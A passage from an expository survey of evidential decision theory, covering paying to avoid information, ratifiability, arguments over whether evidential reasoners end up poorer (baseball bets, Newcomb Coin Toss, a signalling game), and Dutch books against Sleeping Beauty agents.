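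From the evidential point of view, paying therefore lowers the chance of torture by about 0.033. John may have to pay in both rounds, but EDT still recommends paying $2 if he would give more than about $61 to avoid torture. Isaacs and Levinstein say that every major view about self-locating belief supports this calculation. Those views differ on Sleeping Beauty problems, where the number of awakenings depends on a coin toss, but John sees two lights no matter what. His uncertainty about the round is like being unsure of the time.

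### Paying not to know

Evidential reasoners also pay to avoid information in other cases, and some of these payments are easier to defend. In Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box before it chooses, unless it pays them $1 to keep the box closed. The predictor has forecast both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take.

An evidential reasoner knows that if it sees what is in the opaque box, it will take both boxes, as it does when both are transparent. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, looking has an expected value of $11,000, the usual value of two-boxing. If the agent pays the $1 fee to stay ignorant, it will take only the opaque box, which has an expected value of $990,000 before the fee. It would therefore pay the fee, or any amount up to $979,000.

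Isaacs and Levinstein find this troubling, but less so than Torture. The agent in Optional Newcomb would like to commit to one-boxing but cannot. Paying the fee prevents its later self from making a choice that it now considers a mistake. In Torture, John's only later choice is whether to waste another dollar. The ex ante values also differ, since most agents who pay in Optional Newcomb leave with a million, while the prisoners who pay in Torture only end up poorer.

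Refusing free information may still look irrational. The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known argument in 1967 that it always is, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each answer k it might find, whereas an agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all of them. The average of the best values can't be lower than the best of the average values:

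Σ_k Pr(k) × max_A U(A, k) ≥ max_A Σ_k Pr(k) × U(A, k)

Here U(A, k) is the expected utility of act A when the answer is k. The inequality is strict if the answer might change which act is best. Skyrms points out that the proof assumes unconditional probabilities, as in L. J. Savage's older decision theory, and that it fails for EDT. His example is a free peek under the opaque box, which an evidential reasoner refuses.

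Wolfgang Schwarz, in a 2021 blog post called *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, works out what an evidential reasoner would need for the proof to go through. The main condition is that each answer must be as likely given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent doesn't look and takes some particular act:

Pr(k | look) = Pr(k | don't look, A), for every act A and answer k

In Newcomb's problem, the answer "empty" has a probability of 0.99 given that the agent looks, but only 0.01 given that it doesn't look and takes one box. Looking is bad news, so an evidential reasoner can assign free information a negative value. Schwarz's other condition is that knowing the answer must not change how good the outcomes are. This fails when a reader learns who the villain is before reading a crime novel, but anyone would have that reason to avoid the information.

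Causal reasoners sometimes refuse free information too. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz notes that this can happen when the act of learning is evidence about something it doesn't cause. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent may look out of the window to check for rain before choosing between a black box and a white one. If a predictor forecast that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. The agent thinks each forecast equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by its current estimate. So a causal reasoner prefers not to look. Avoiding information therefore can't be what makes a theory ostrich-like, because CDT would then be ostrich-like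 too.

### What counts as an ostrich

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, distinguishes several senses of the ostrich charge in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021). Isaacs and Levinstein report that in some of these senses the charge applies to every standard theory, while in others it doesn't apply even to EDT. Ahmed prefers to reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic.

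EDT doesn't recommend the pill. John would evaluate it with his current probabilities, and his chance of torture given a red light and the pill is still 90%, however cheerful he expects to feel. He also doesn't deceive himself when he pays to rig the light. His credence of 0.867 is accurate, because 86.7% of the red flashes that payers see precede torture.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition. They object that John pays a dollar for something worthless, which is true even on Ahmed's definition. They also concede that any sensible decision theory comes out best by its own standard, so John's failure to maximise causal expected utility doesn't by itself refute EDT. A critic can at most find a case in which the evidential standard itself looks foolish. An evidential reasoner's best defence of paying after the termite letter is still that he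 should go by what is likely given everything he knows, but this is harder to accept from someone who has made the bad news less reliable himself.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement would probably keep John from paying the dollar. Under this requirement, an act must still look best when the agent supposes he has decided on it. John imagines that he has decided to pay and asks whether he would still rather pay than refuse at the last moment. Someone who decides to pay now will also have decided to pay in round 1 if he saw red then, and refusing at the last moment wouldn't change that. Refusing would save $1 without changing the chance of torture, so the decision to pay fails the test. The decision to refuse passes, because paying at the last moment wouldn't mean that he had paid before.

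This assumes that a slip in one round doesn't come with a slip in the other, which seems reasonable. In XOR blackmail the requirement didn't help, because the predictor foresees any slip.

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that requiring ratifiability would plausibly change the result, but they reply that their target is classic EDT and that the requirement sometimes forbids every option. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the example of Death in Damascus. Death, who reliably predicts where people will be, tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost. Whichever city she decides on, she then expects Death to be there and would rather be in the other, so neither decision is ratifiable.

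Simon Huttegger has tried to improve on the requirement by modelling deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent revises its probabilities as it leans towards one act or the other. Khan finds that this model leads an evidential reasoner to the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, but to a resolute answer in Death in Damascus only under further, questionable assumptions.

### Does John know that he will decide the same way?

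The case assumes John is certain that he always makes the same decision on seeing red. Isaacs and Levinstein call this an entirely mundane kind of self-prediction, and say that the case still works if he is less than certain. For readers who think memory loss makes an agent irrational, they offer a version with twins who are sure to choose alike. Suppose John thinks he is as likely to pay as to refuse, and that his decisions in the two rounds would match with probability 0.9. His credence in torture is then about 0.870 if he pays and 0.896 if he refuses. Even if the probability of a match is only 0.6, the figures are 0.880 and 0.886, and someone who dreads torture enough will still pay.

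John only needs to think that whatever he does now, he probably does in the other round as well. He can think this without being sure whether he will pay, so it isn't a problem if he can't predict his own choice while he is still making it. Lewis insists in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that a person who is still deliberating is not yet sure what he will do.

Why the decisions match matters more. If they match only because John has the same inclination in both rounds, the inclination screens off the act, as it did when the termite predictor read inclinations, and he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence obviously can't help John, because only an actual payment rigs the device. But he has to infer whether he made that payment, and his inclinations are evidence about it. Their argument succeeds only if the act itself is evidence about the other round even when he knows how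 he is inclined. They can stipulate this, but then the self-prediction is less mundane than they suggest.

In the plain version, John faces the same situation twice, so it is natural to think he will do the same thing both times. With bright and dim lights, the situations differ, because the extra coin ensures that if a red light is dim in one round, any red light in the other is bright. Paying now is good news only if what John does on seeing dim red is evidence about what he does on seeing bright red. An evidential reasoner could refuse to draw that inference.

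Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, considers the same escape for an agent who makes decisions in black rooms and white rooms, and finds it highly unappealing. Since a counterexample only has to work for some way of filling in the details, one can add that a neurological examination has shown that the room's colour does not influence the part of her brain that makes decisions. Even without the examination, he thinks, her choice in a white room should by default affect what she believes about her choice in a black one. Brightness seems no more relevant to John's decision than the colour of the walls is to hers.

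Still, Isaacs and Levinstein go too far when they add that John would prefer paying on any red light to paying on only one kind. Suppose he has just seen a dim red light. If his policy is to pay only when the light is bright, his credence in torture is again 0.867, because a bright red light in round 1 would have led him to rig the device, and he keeps the dollar his captors are asking for now. Similarly, after a bright red light, he would prefer to be someone who pays only when the light is dim. In either case, he would like to have paid in the other round and not to pay in this one. He pays now only because, if he refuses, he can't believe that he paid in the other round.

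## Do evidential reasoners end up poorer in multi-stage and repeated choices?

A defender of EDT can admit that John wastes a dollar and still point to Newcomb's problem, where evidential reasoners usually do far better than causal reasoners. Causal theorists would like a case in which the evidential reasoner ends up poorer instead. According to Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Lewis looked for one in 1981 and concluded that none exists. If an evidential reasoner were certain that the supposedly irrational choice came with a prearranged fortune, EDT would recommend that choice and she would make it. Later philosophers have tried to get around this by spreading the choice over several rounds or stages.

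### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Behind the one-boxers' taunt is an argument that Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend, and that Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
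4. CDT is therefore committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Wells objects that their argument assumes what is in dispute if "rational" just means "having the highest expected return", because an act's expected return is the value EDT assigns it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, and a good explanation would be that they followed better advice.

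Two-boxers attribute the difference to the better opportunities that someone gave the winners, and they say the same about the people who press the "blonde" button. In a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Schwarz imagines a host who gives causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT.

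Gallow concludes in *Riches and Rationality* that the mark of a rational agent is the wealth it creates in the long run, such as the two-boxer's extra $1,000, not the wealth it ends up with. Ahmed attacks the excuse about opportunities by comparing Newcomb's problem with Frankfurt cases, in which someone acts of his own accord but a bystander would have made him do the same thing if he hadn't. He argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of which opportunities the agent lacks in those cases cannot use the excuse.

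### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, tries to turn the taunt round. Mary, an evidential reasoner, has to bet on each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game, she must choose one of two bets:

- A bet on the Yankees wins her $1 if they win and loses her $2 if they don't.
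- A bet on the Red Sox wins her $2 if they win and loses her $1 if they don't.

Without further information, she would bet on the Yankees, because that bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, while the Red Sox bet has an expected value of 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. But just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

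If the predictor tells Mary that she will win her bet, she expects to gain $1 by backing the Yankees or $2 by backing the Red Sox. If the predictor tells her that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox bet is better by $1 in both cases, so she always backs the team that usually loses. Arntzenius's causal reasoner still thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning, since he can't tell from the announcement alone which team will win, so he backs them every time.

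Over 1,000 games, of which the Yankees win 900, the results are as follows.

| | Always backs the Red Sox | Always backs the Yankees |
|---|---|---|
| Games before which the predictor announces a win | 100, at +$2 each | 900, at +$1 each |
| Games before which the predictor announces a loss | 900, at −$1 each | 100, at −$2 each |
| Total | −$700 | +$700 |

In each of the first two rows, the Red Sox bettor does a dollar better per game, but she finishes $1,400 behind because she is in the losing row nine times out of ten. The same pattern appeared in XOR blackmail, where payers were better off among the people who received the letter but worse off overall.

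Judged before the announcement, Mary's expected loss is 70 cents per game, which is $1.40 worse than the causal reasoner's expected result. She wins one bet in ten, so the loss isn't certain. Arntzenius requires her to place one of the two bets, so she couldn't have declined both.

### Were the averages the right ones?

Ahmed and Price make two objections. They first argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that an act affects the past. The predictor couldn't always tell some bettors the truth. If a bettor backs the Yankees when told he will win and the Red Sox when told he will lose, both announcements would be false on a day when the Red Sox are going to win. The predictor can always tell Mary the truth, but only because what she hears doesn't affect her bet.

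Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. As Wells explains it, Mary expects the Red Sox bet to do worse only before she hears the announcement, when EDT doesn't recommend it. Once she hears that she will win, she belongs with the people who win their bets, and among them the Red Sox bettors gain twice as much. If she hears that she will lose, she belongs with the people who lose, and the Red Sox bettors do better among them too. So EDT never recommends the Red Sox bet at a time when she expects it to do worse.

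Wells accepts this but adds a difficulty for the causal reasoner. Arntzenius assumes that this reasoner has no opinion about how he will bet. Suppose instead that he knows his own habits, is confident that he will back the Yankees, and hears that he will lose. He can infer that the Red Sox will win, so he should back them. But if he expects to do that, he can infer that the Yankees will win. He is like Tereza in Death in Damascus, who wants to be in the other city as soon as she has picked one. If the predictor would keep quiet for a small fee, a self-aware causal reasoner would pay it, as Mary would. Both would then back the Yankees and earn the same amount.

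### Ahmed's check-up and the money pump

The 70 cents would go on draining away for as long as the games continued, which makes the case look like a money pump. Ahmed answers it in his 2014 book with the example of a weekly medical check-up that costs $1. People are ill in 90% of the weeks in which they have the check-up and in only 10% of the weeks in which they don't, because they tend to go when they already feel unwell. The payoffs are:

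| | Well this week | Ill this week |
|---|---|---|
| Check-up | 1 | 0 |
| No check-up | 2 | −1 |

People who have the check-up average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and people who stay at home average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. Yet someone who has been fainting all weekend and is fairly sure she is ill should obviously have the check-up. The averages still hold for the population, but she knows something more specific about herself. Ahmed thinks Mary is in the same position once she hears the announcement.

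The analogy breaks down in one important respect, because the announcements depend on how Mary bets, whereas the patient's symptoms don't depend on whether the patient has the check-up. A patient who made it a rule never to see the doctor would have just as many fainting spells. If Mary made it a rule to back the Yankees, she would be told nine times out of ten, instead of one time in ten, that she was going to win. Ahmed can still insist that adopting a rule and placing a bet after the announcement are separate decisions, and that EDT handles each correctly on the evidence available at the time.

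Schwarz grants that in this sense Mary doesn't do foreseeably worse, but he asks why anyone should judge a decision rule by its expected payoff at the time of choice, calculated from probabilities conditional on the act. Judging a rule this way amounts to checking whether it agrees with EDT, so the argument from riches would assume EDT. Schwarz would compare only agents who face the same facts outside their control, which in Newcomb's problem means the same contents in the opaque box. On that comparison, two-boxers always get more money. He admits that he can't justify this standard without begging the question either.

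Arntzenius also links EDT to money pumps in the strict sense, through preferences that change predictably. In his example, a customer gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside his door. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but he knows that tomorrow he will prefer juice again and pay 10 cents to switch back. He would end up 20 cents poorer, with the juice he would have had anyway. A customer who looks ahead can avoid this sure loss by refusing to pay today.

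An evidential reasoner has preferences of this kind in Newcomb's problem, because she knows in advance that seeing the contents of the boxes would make her switch from one-boxing to two-boxing. Ahmed sees nothing wrong with this, because he thinks choosing with the information and choosing without it are different problems, in which different acts can be rational.

He also argues that causal reasoners have foreseeable regrets of their own, and Arntzenius agrees. In a case Arntzenius takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills every psychopath. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is. By the CDT formula, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so he decides to press. But only a psychopath would be likely to press such a button. Once he has decided, he puts his chance of being a psychopath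 at 90%, so pressing is now worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

An evidential reasoner who foresees that she will change her mind won't pay a merchant to switch her back and forth, but she will pay him to prevent the change. In Optional Newcomb she does this by paying to keep the box closed. She usually still leaves with a million, so a causal reasoner can hardly use the case to show that she ends up poor. Wells set out to find a case where she pays for the same kind of protection and does end up poorer.

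### Equal opportunity

Wells thinks agents' earnings are evidence about their rationality only if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. Their circumstances, meaning the factors outside their control that determine what each act would bring about, must not differ systematically between groups. A simple gamble meets this condition. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and the agent may buy the box for $3,000 or take it for nothing. People who take it for nothing gain $1,000 on average, and people who buy it lose $2,000. Both groups have the same chance of getting a cheque, so the buyers do worse only because of their choice.

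Wells's problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, adds a predictor and a light:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts the cheque in the box after heads or the invoice after tails.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box or take it for nothing.
3. If the box contains the cheque and she forecast "take", she turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and she forecast "buy", she turns the light off. In the other two cases she tosses a coin of her own to decide.
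4. The agent may look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.
5. The agent buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for nothing.

The distributor has filled the box before the predictor arrives, so nobody gets more cheques than anybody else.

Eva is an evidential reasoner who knows she will remain one, and for simplicity the predictor never errs. If the light is on and Eva buys, the predictor must have forecast "buy", and in that case the light would be on only if the box contained the cheque. Buying is therefore worth a certain $3,000. If she takes the box instead, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. If the light is off and she takes the box, it certainly contains the invoice, but if she buys, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the cheque.

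| | Value of buying, by the EDT formula | Value of taking |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

So Eva will buy the box whatever the light shows, although before looking she would much rather take it for nothing. The averages reverse as they did in the baseball case. Buyers do better whether the light is on or off, but it is off for three in four buyers and only one in four takers. Eva can foresee this. If she looks, she will buy, which is worth −$2,000. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for nothing, which is worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. So she pays the fee, and would pay up to $3,000.

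Casey, a causal reasoner, looks at the light and takes the box for free. Whatever the light shows about the contents, buying the box would leave him $3,000 worse off. After heads he has $6,000 and Eva has $4,000. After tails he has lost $4,000 and she has lost $6,000. Eva therefore has a guaranteed shortfall of $2,000 relative to Casey. She also has an expected loss of $1,000, which she could have avoided by keeping the fee and taking the box. She doesn't have a sure loss, because she makes money half the time.

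Wells shows that the case still works with a 99% reliable predictor. At these prices, the predictor has to be about 97% reliable, much more than the blackmailer needed. If the box cost $1,000 and the fee were below $1,000, 75% would be enough.

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself at the start to look and then take the box. Some philosophers think a result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only when agents can't bind themselves. Wells replies that Casey can't bind himself either, so this can't explain why Eva does worse. He would disregard a result only if no rival theory could avoid it without binding, and here CDT does. By the same standard, however, the $0.20 that a causal reasoner pays on Monday to escape Tuesday's offer of boxes counts against CDT, because an evidential reasoner keeps that money without binding herself.

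### Do Eva and Casey face the same problem?

Ahmed (2020) denies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidential reasoners do worse. He derives four possible problems from her example and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal reasoners in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also presents his own case, in which causal reasoners have the same opportunities as evidential reasoners but end up poorer.

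Part of his reply, as Weatherson reports it, is that Eva and Casey have different credences at the first stage, so the comparison isn't like for like. Eva expects to buy the box if she looks, and Casey expects to take it. This reply has some merit. A causal reasoner who expected to become an evidential reasoner before the second stage would pay the fee too. Casey would do everything Eva actually does if he were in her place with her expectations, and she never makes the purchase that the critics find foolish.

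But her expectation is accurate only because she would buy the box. If her beliefs about her later choices justify paying the fee, then EDT can't be faulted at the first stage for what it would recommend at the second. Weatherson replies that credences also differ in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer thinks his opaque box is empty and the one-boxer thinks hers is full. If such differences invalidate a comparison of earnings, then the comparison that Ahmed and Price began with is also invalid.

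### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson also has a case that doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do later. A chooser plays against a predictor who gains by guessing correctly how a coin landed:

1. The predictor forecasts the chooser's whole strategy, meaning what the chooser will do after heads and what the chooser will do after tails.
2. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the chooser.
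3. The chooser publicly plays Up or Down.
4. The predictor guesses the coin from the move and her forecast. If she forecast the same move for both results, or the move surprises her, she tosses a coin to make her guess.

The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
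| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, anyone would play Up, and the predictor knows it. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the predictor forecast Up for tails too, she guesses the coin at random, so Up is worth (40 + 28) / 2 = 34 and Down is worth (0 + 44) / 2 = 22. If she forecast Down for tails, she takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up gives the chooser 40 and Down gives 44.

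An evidential reasoner assumes that the forecast matches her move, compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down, and plays Down. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal theorists disagree about this choice because neither move is better against both forecasts. Some side with EDT, some allow either move, and James Joyce says the answer depends on how likely the chooser initially thought each move was. Weatherson uses the theory from Gallow's 2020 paper, which in this game means adding the two figures for each move. Up scores 34 + 40 = 74 and Down scores 22 + 44 = 66, so a chooser who follows the theory plays Up after tails as well. The predictor then learns nothing from the move and guesses at random, and the chooser averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

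The evidential reasoner falls short by 85 on average but never makes a loss, since she always gets at least 40. Ahmed's complaint about credences doesn't apply, because after tails both choosers believe that they would have played Up after heads and that the predictor knew this.

Oddly, she does better than Gallow's chooser after tails, where they play differently, getting 44 to his average of 34. She does worse after heads, where they both play Up, getting 40 to his average of 220, because her choice of Up reveals how the coin landed and his doesn't. A defender of EDT could therefore make the same excuse as two-boxers, that the predictor gave him better opportunities. This wouldn't undermine Weatherson's point, since he is attacking the argument from riches and not EDT.

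He makes the point by varying the payoff of 400. If that payoff is x, Gallow's chooser averages (108 + x) / 4 and the evidential reasoner still averages 42, so the evidential reasoner does better whenever x is below 60. Yet x doesn't affect either chooser's decision after tails, the only place where they disagree, and both play Up after heads as long as x is above 0. Lowering x from 400 to a value between 0 and 60 therefore reverses their ranking without changing either one's choices.

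Weatherson claims that for almost any pair of theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. He doesn't prove the general claim, but EDT and Gallow's theory are such a pair, since Gallow's chooser takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and usually ends up poorer. Weatherson limits his conclusion to theories that, like these two, choose by what can still happen from the time of the decision. He leaves open whether functional decision theorists, who also consider which procedure would have been best from the beginning, can consistently argue from who ends up richer.

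## Can evidential reasoners be led into a sure loss in Sleeping Beauty problems?

An evidential reasoner does not face a sure loss in any of the cases so far. Mary wins one baseball bet in ten, and Eva makes money whenever the coin lands heads. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* describes a set of bets that guarantees an evidential reasoner a loss in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about self-locating belief. Before this paper, EDT had seemed to protect against Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty problems.

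### Halfers and thirders

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all the rules, but when she wakes up she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

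"Halfers" say 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking up. "Thirders", who have written most of the published defences, say 1/3, because only a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times.

Adam Elga, who made the problem famous in 2000, argued that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3. If she learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since the two awakenings feel the same. So heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday each have a probability of 1/3.

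Lewis replied in 2001 with a defense of the halfer position, giving heads a probability of 1/2 and each of the tails awakenings 1/4. Oddly, his Beauty has to raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

### Hitchcock's bets

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question with a Dutch book. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At every awakening, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. Her net gains are as follows.

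| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer considers each bet exactly fair, so the bookmaker can improve the terms slightly to make her want to accept. A thirder rejects the waking bets because she values each at ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10, or about −3.3.

Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that a halfer will take such bets only if she is also a causal reasoner. An evidential halfer assumes that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days. If she accepts, she therefore gains 10 after heads and loses 20 after tails. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the expected value of accepting is −5, so she declines.

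Draper and Pust (2008) took this kind of worry seriously and offered a new Dutch book in support of 1/3 in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*. In their version, the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday before the bookmaker offers the second bet. If the Sunday bet is the same as Hitchcock's, the second could cost 20 and pay 30 on heads. A halfer who follows Lewis now gives heads a probability of 2/3, so she considers the price fair and loses 5 overall however the coin lands. She places this bet only once, so it makes no difference whether she reasons causally or evidentially. A double halfer values the same bet at 15, so she declines it and avoids the sure loss.

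### Briggs's pairing

R. A. Briggs went further in 2010 and found a matching Dutch book against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. An evidential thirder assumes that she wins the 5 twice if the coin landed tails, so she values the waking bet at −⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 10 = 0 and accepts it if the payoff is raised slightly. She then loses about 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

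| | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Hitchcock's book guarantees a loss | Immune |
| Thirder | Immune | Briggs's book guarantees a loss |

Briggs proved the two claims of immunity as well. Let P(W) be the probability of a possible world W before Beauty goes to sleep, N(W) the number of times she wakes up in it, and X(W) what a single waking bet brings her there. Causal thirders and evidential halfers both accept the bet exactly when

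Σ_W P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

The evidential halfer multiplies the payoff in each world W by N(W), the number of awakenings in W, because she assumes she bets the same way at every awakening. The causal thirder counts only one bet, but her credence in W is already proportional to P(W) × N(W). The sum of P(W) × N(W) × payoff over all worlds is also the ex ante value of accepting the bet at every awakening. If every bet in a set has a positive ex ante value, the whole set does too, so it can't lose in every world.

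In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer sets out the conditions under which a causal thirder is safe from a sure loss. Beauty must know at the start which bets the bookmaker will offer her. Her betting must not affect her later awakenings or the outcomes of other bets. The bookmaker must offer the same bet whenever she has the same information.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position partly by arguing that CDT is unsuited to the problem, which would leave no one for Hitchcock's Dutch book to exploit. It describes a causal Beauty as believing that her other self may make any possible decision, but CDT doesn't require this. A causal halfer can be certain that she bets the same way on both days and still accept Hitchcock's waking bet, because accepting now has no effect on what she loses on the other day.

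Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that all these arguments have Beauty maximise the expected value of her bets. Someone who repeatedly does that with her whole fortune will eventually go bankrupt. He instead has Beauty maximise the long-run growth of her wealth, using a rule called the Kelly criterion to decide what fraction to stake. If she can bet on tails at even odds, her wealth grows fastest when she stakes nothing on Sunday and a third of it at each awakening, which is what the Kelly criterion prescribes for someone who thinks tails 2/3 likely.

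Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow is safe from Dutch books, and he constructs one against halfers. Its waking bet multiplies her wealth by 3/2 after heads and by slightly more than 2/3 after tails. His halfer accepts because the product of these two numbers is slightly more than 1, but she counts only one bet after tails, although there are two. An evidential halfer would count both, get a product of about 2/3, and decline. His result therefore counts against causal halfers, as Hitchcock's did, and doesn't undermine Briggs's pairing.

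### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes up. Conitzer drops this assumption in a variant where the researchers wake Beauty exactly twice, on Monday and on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. They toss two fair coins to choose the colours of her rooms. Coin 1 determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Coin 2 has sides marked "grey" and "opposite". If it lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is black when Monday's was white, and white when Monday's was black.

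The bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

- Bet 1, which he offers once before the experiment, costs 20 and pays 42 if coin 2 lands Grey.
- Bet 2, which he offers whenever Beauty wakes up in a white or black room, costs 24 and pays 33 if coin 2 landed Opposite.

The four possible worlds are equally likely. If Beauty accepts everything, she loses 2 in each of them.

| Monday's and Tuesday's rooms | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
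|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both kinds of reasoner accept bet 1, because a half chance of 42 is worth 21 and costs only 20.

Suppose Beauty wakes up in a white room. This rules out "black, grey" and leaves three worlds, each of which contains exactly one white room. Halfers and thirders should therefore agree that each world has a probability of 1/3, and that coin 2 landed Opposite with probability 2/3. The causal reasoner declines bet 2 because it costs 24 and she expects it to pay only 2/3 × 33 = 22.

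The evidential reasoner also treats her choice as evidence about what she does in the black room. The bet there is the same and the situation is symmetrical, so if she accepts in white, she presumably accepts in black. If coin 2 landed Opposite, she wins 9 twice. If it landed Grey, today is Monday, and she loses 24 once. The value of accepting is ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, while the value of refusing is 0. So she accepts, and in a black room she accepts for the same reason.

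Before the experiment, a policy of accepting bet 2 is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. Bet 1 is worth 1, so the two together give the loss of 2. An evidential reasoner can work this out on Sunday, and the bookmaker can explain his whole plan to her. He never needs to know more than she does, because he can go to sleep and lose his memory along with her.

### What goes wrong in the white room

Conitzer attributes the loss to selection bias. A black room occurs in three of the four worlds. Accepting bet 2 there wins 9 in two of them and loses 24 in the third, "black, grey". When Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, grey", so she counts what she would win in black rooms but not what she would lose. The causal reasoner ignores black rooms while she is in a white one, so the bias can't affect her.

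From a causal thirder's point of view, an evidential halfer makes two mistakes in the original problem. She counts the effects of her act once for every awakening that resembles the present one, and she fails to give extra probability to worlds with several awakenings that she can't tell apart from it. The mistakes cancel out because the awakenings that resemble the present one are the same ones she can't tell apart from it. Awakenings in a white room and a black room resemble each other in everything that matters to the decision, but Beauty can tell them apart, so she still makes the first mistake and the second no longer cancels it.

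This is why changing her mind about halfing doesn't help an evidential reasoner. A few halfers might dispute the figures, since some interpretations of halfing differ on what Beauty learns from coloured papers or rooms. Conitzer considers one that treats her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings in the actual world. It also gives 1/3 for each remaining world, because each has two awakenings, one of them in a white room. A halfer could get a different answer by insisting that awakenings in grey rooms don't belong in the comparison. Conitzer replies that the only apparent reason to exclude them is that the bookmaker offers no bet there, and credences shouldn't depend on that.

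### How strong must the correlation be?

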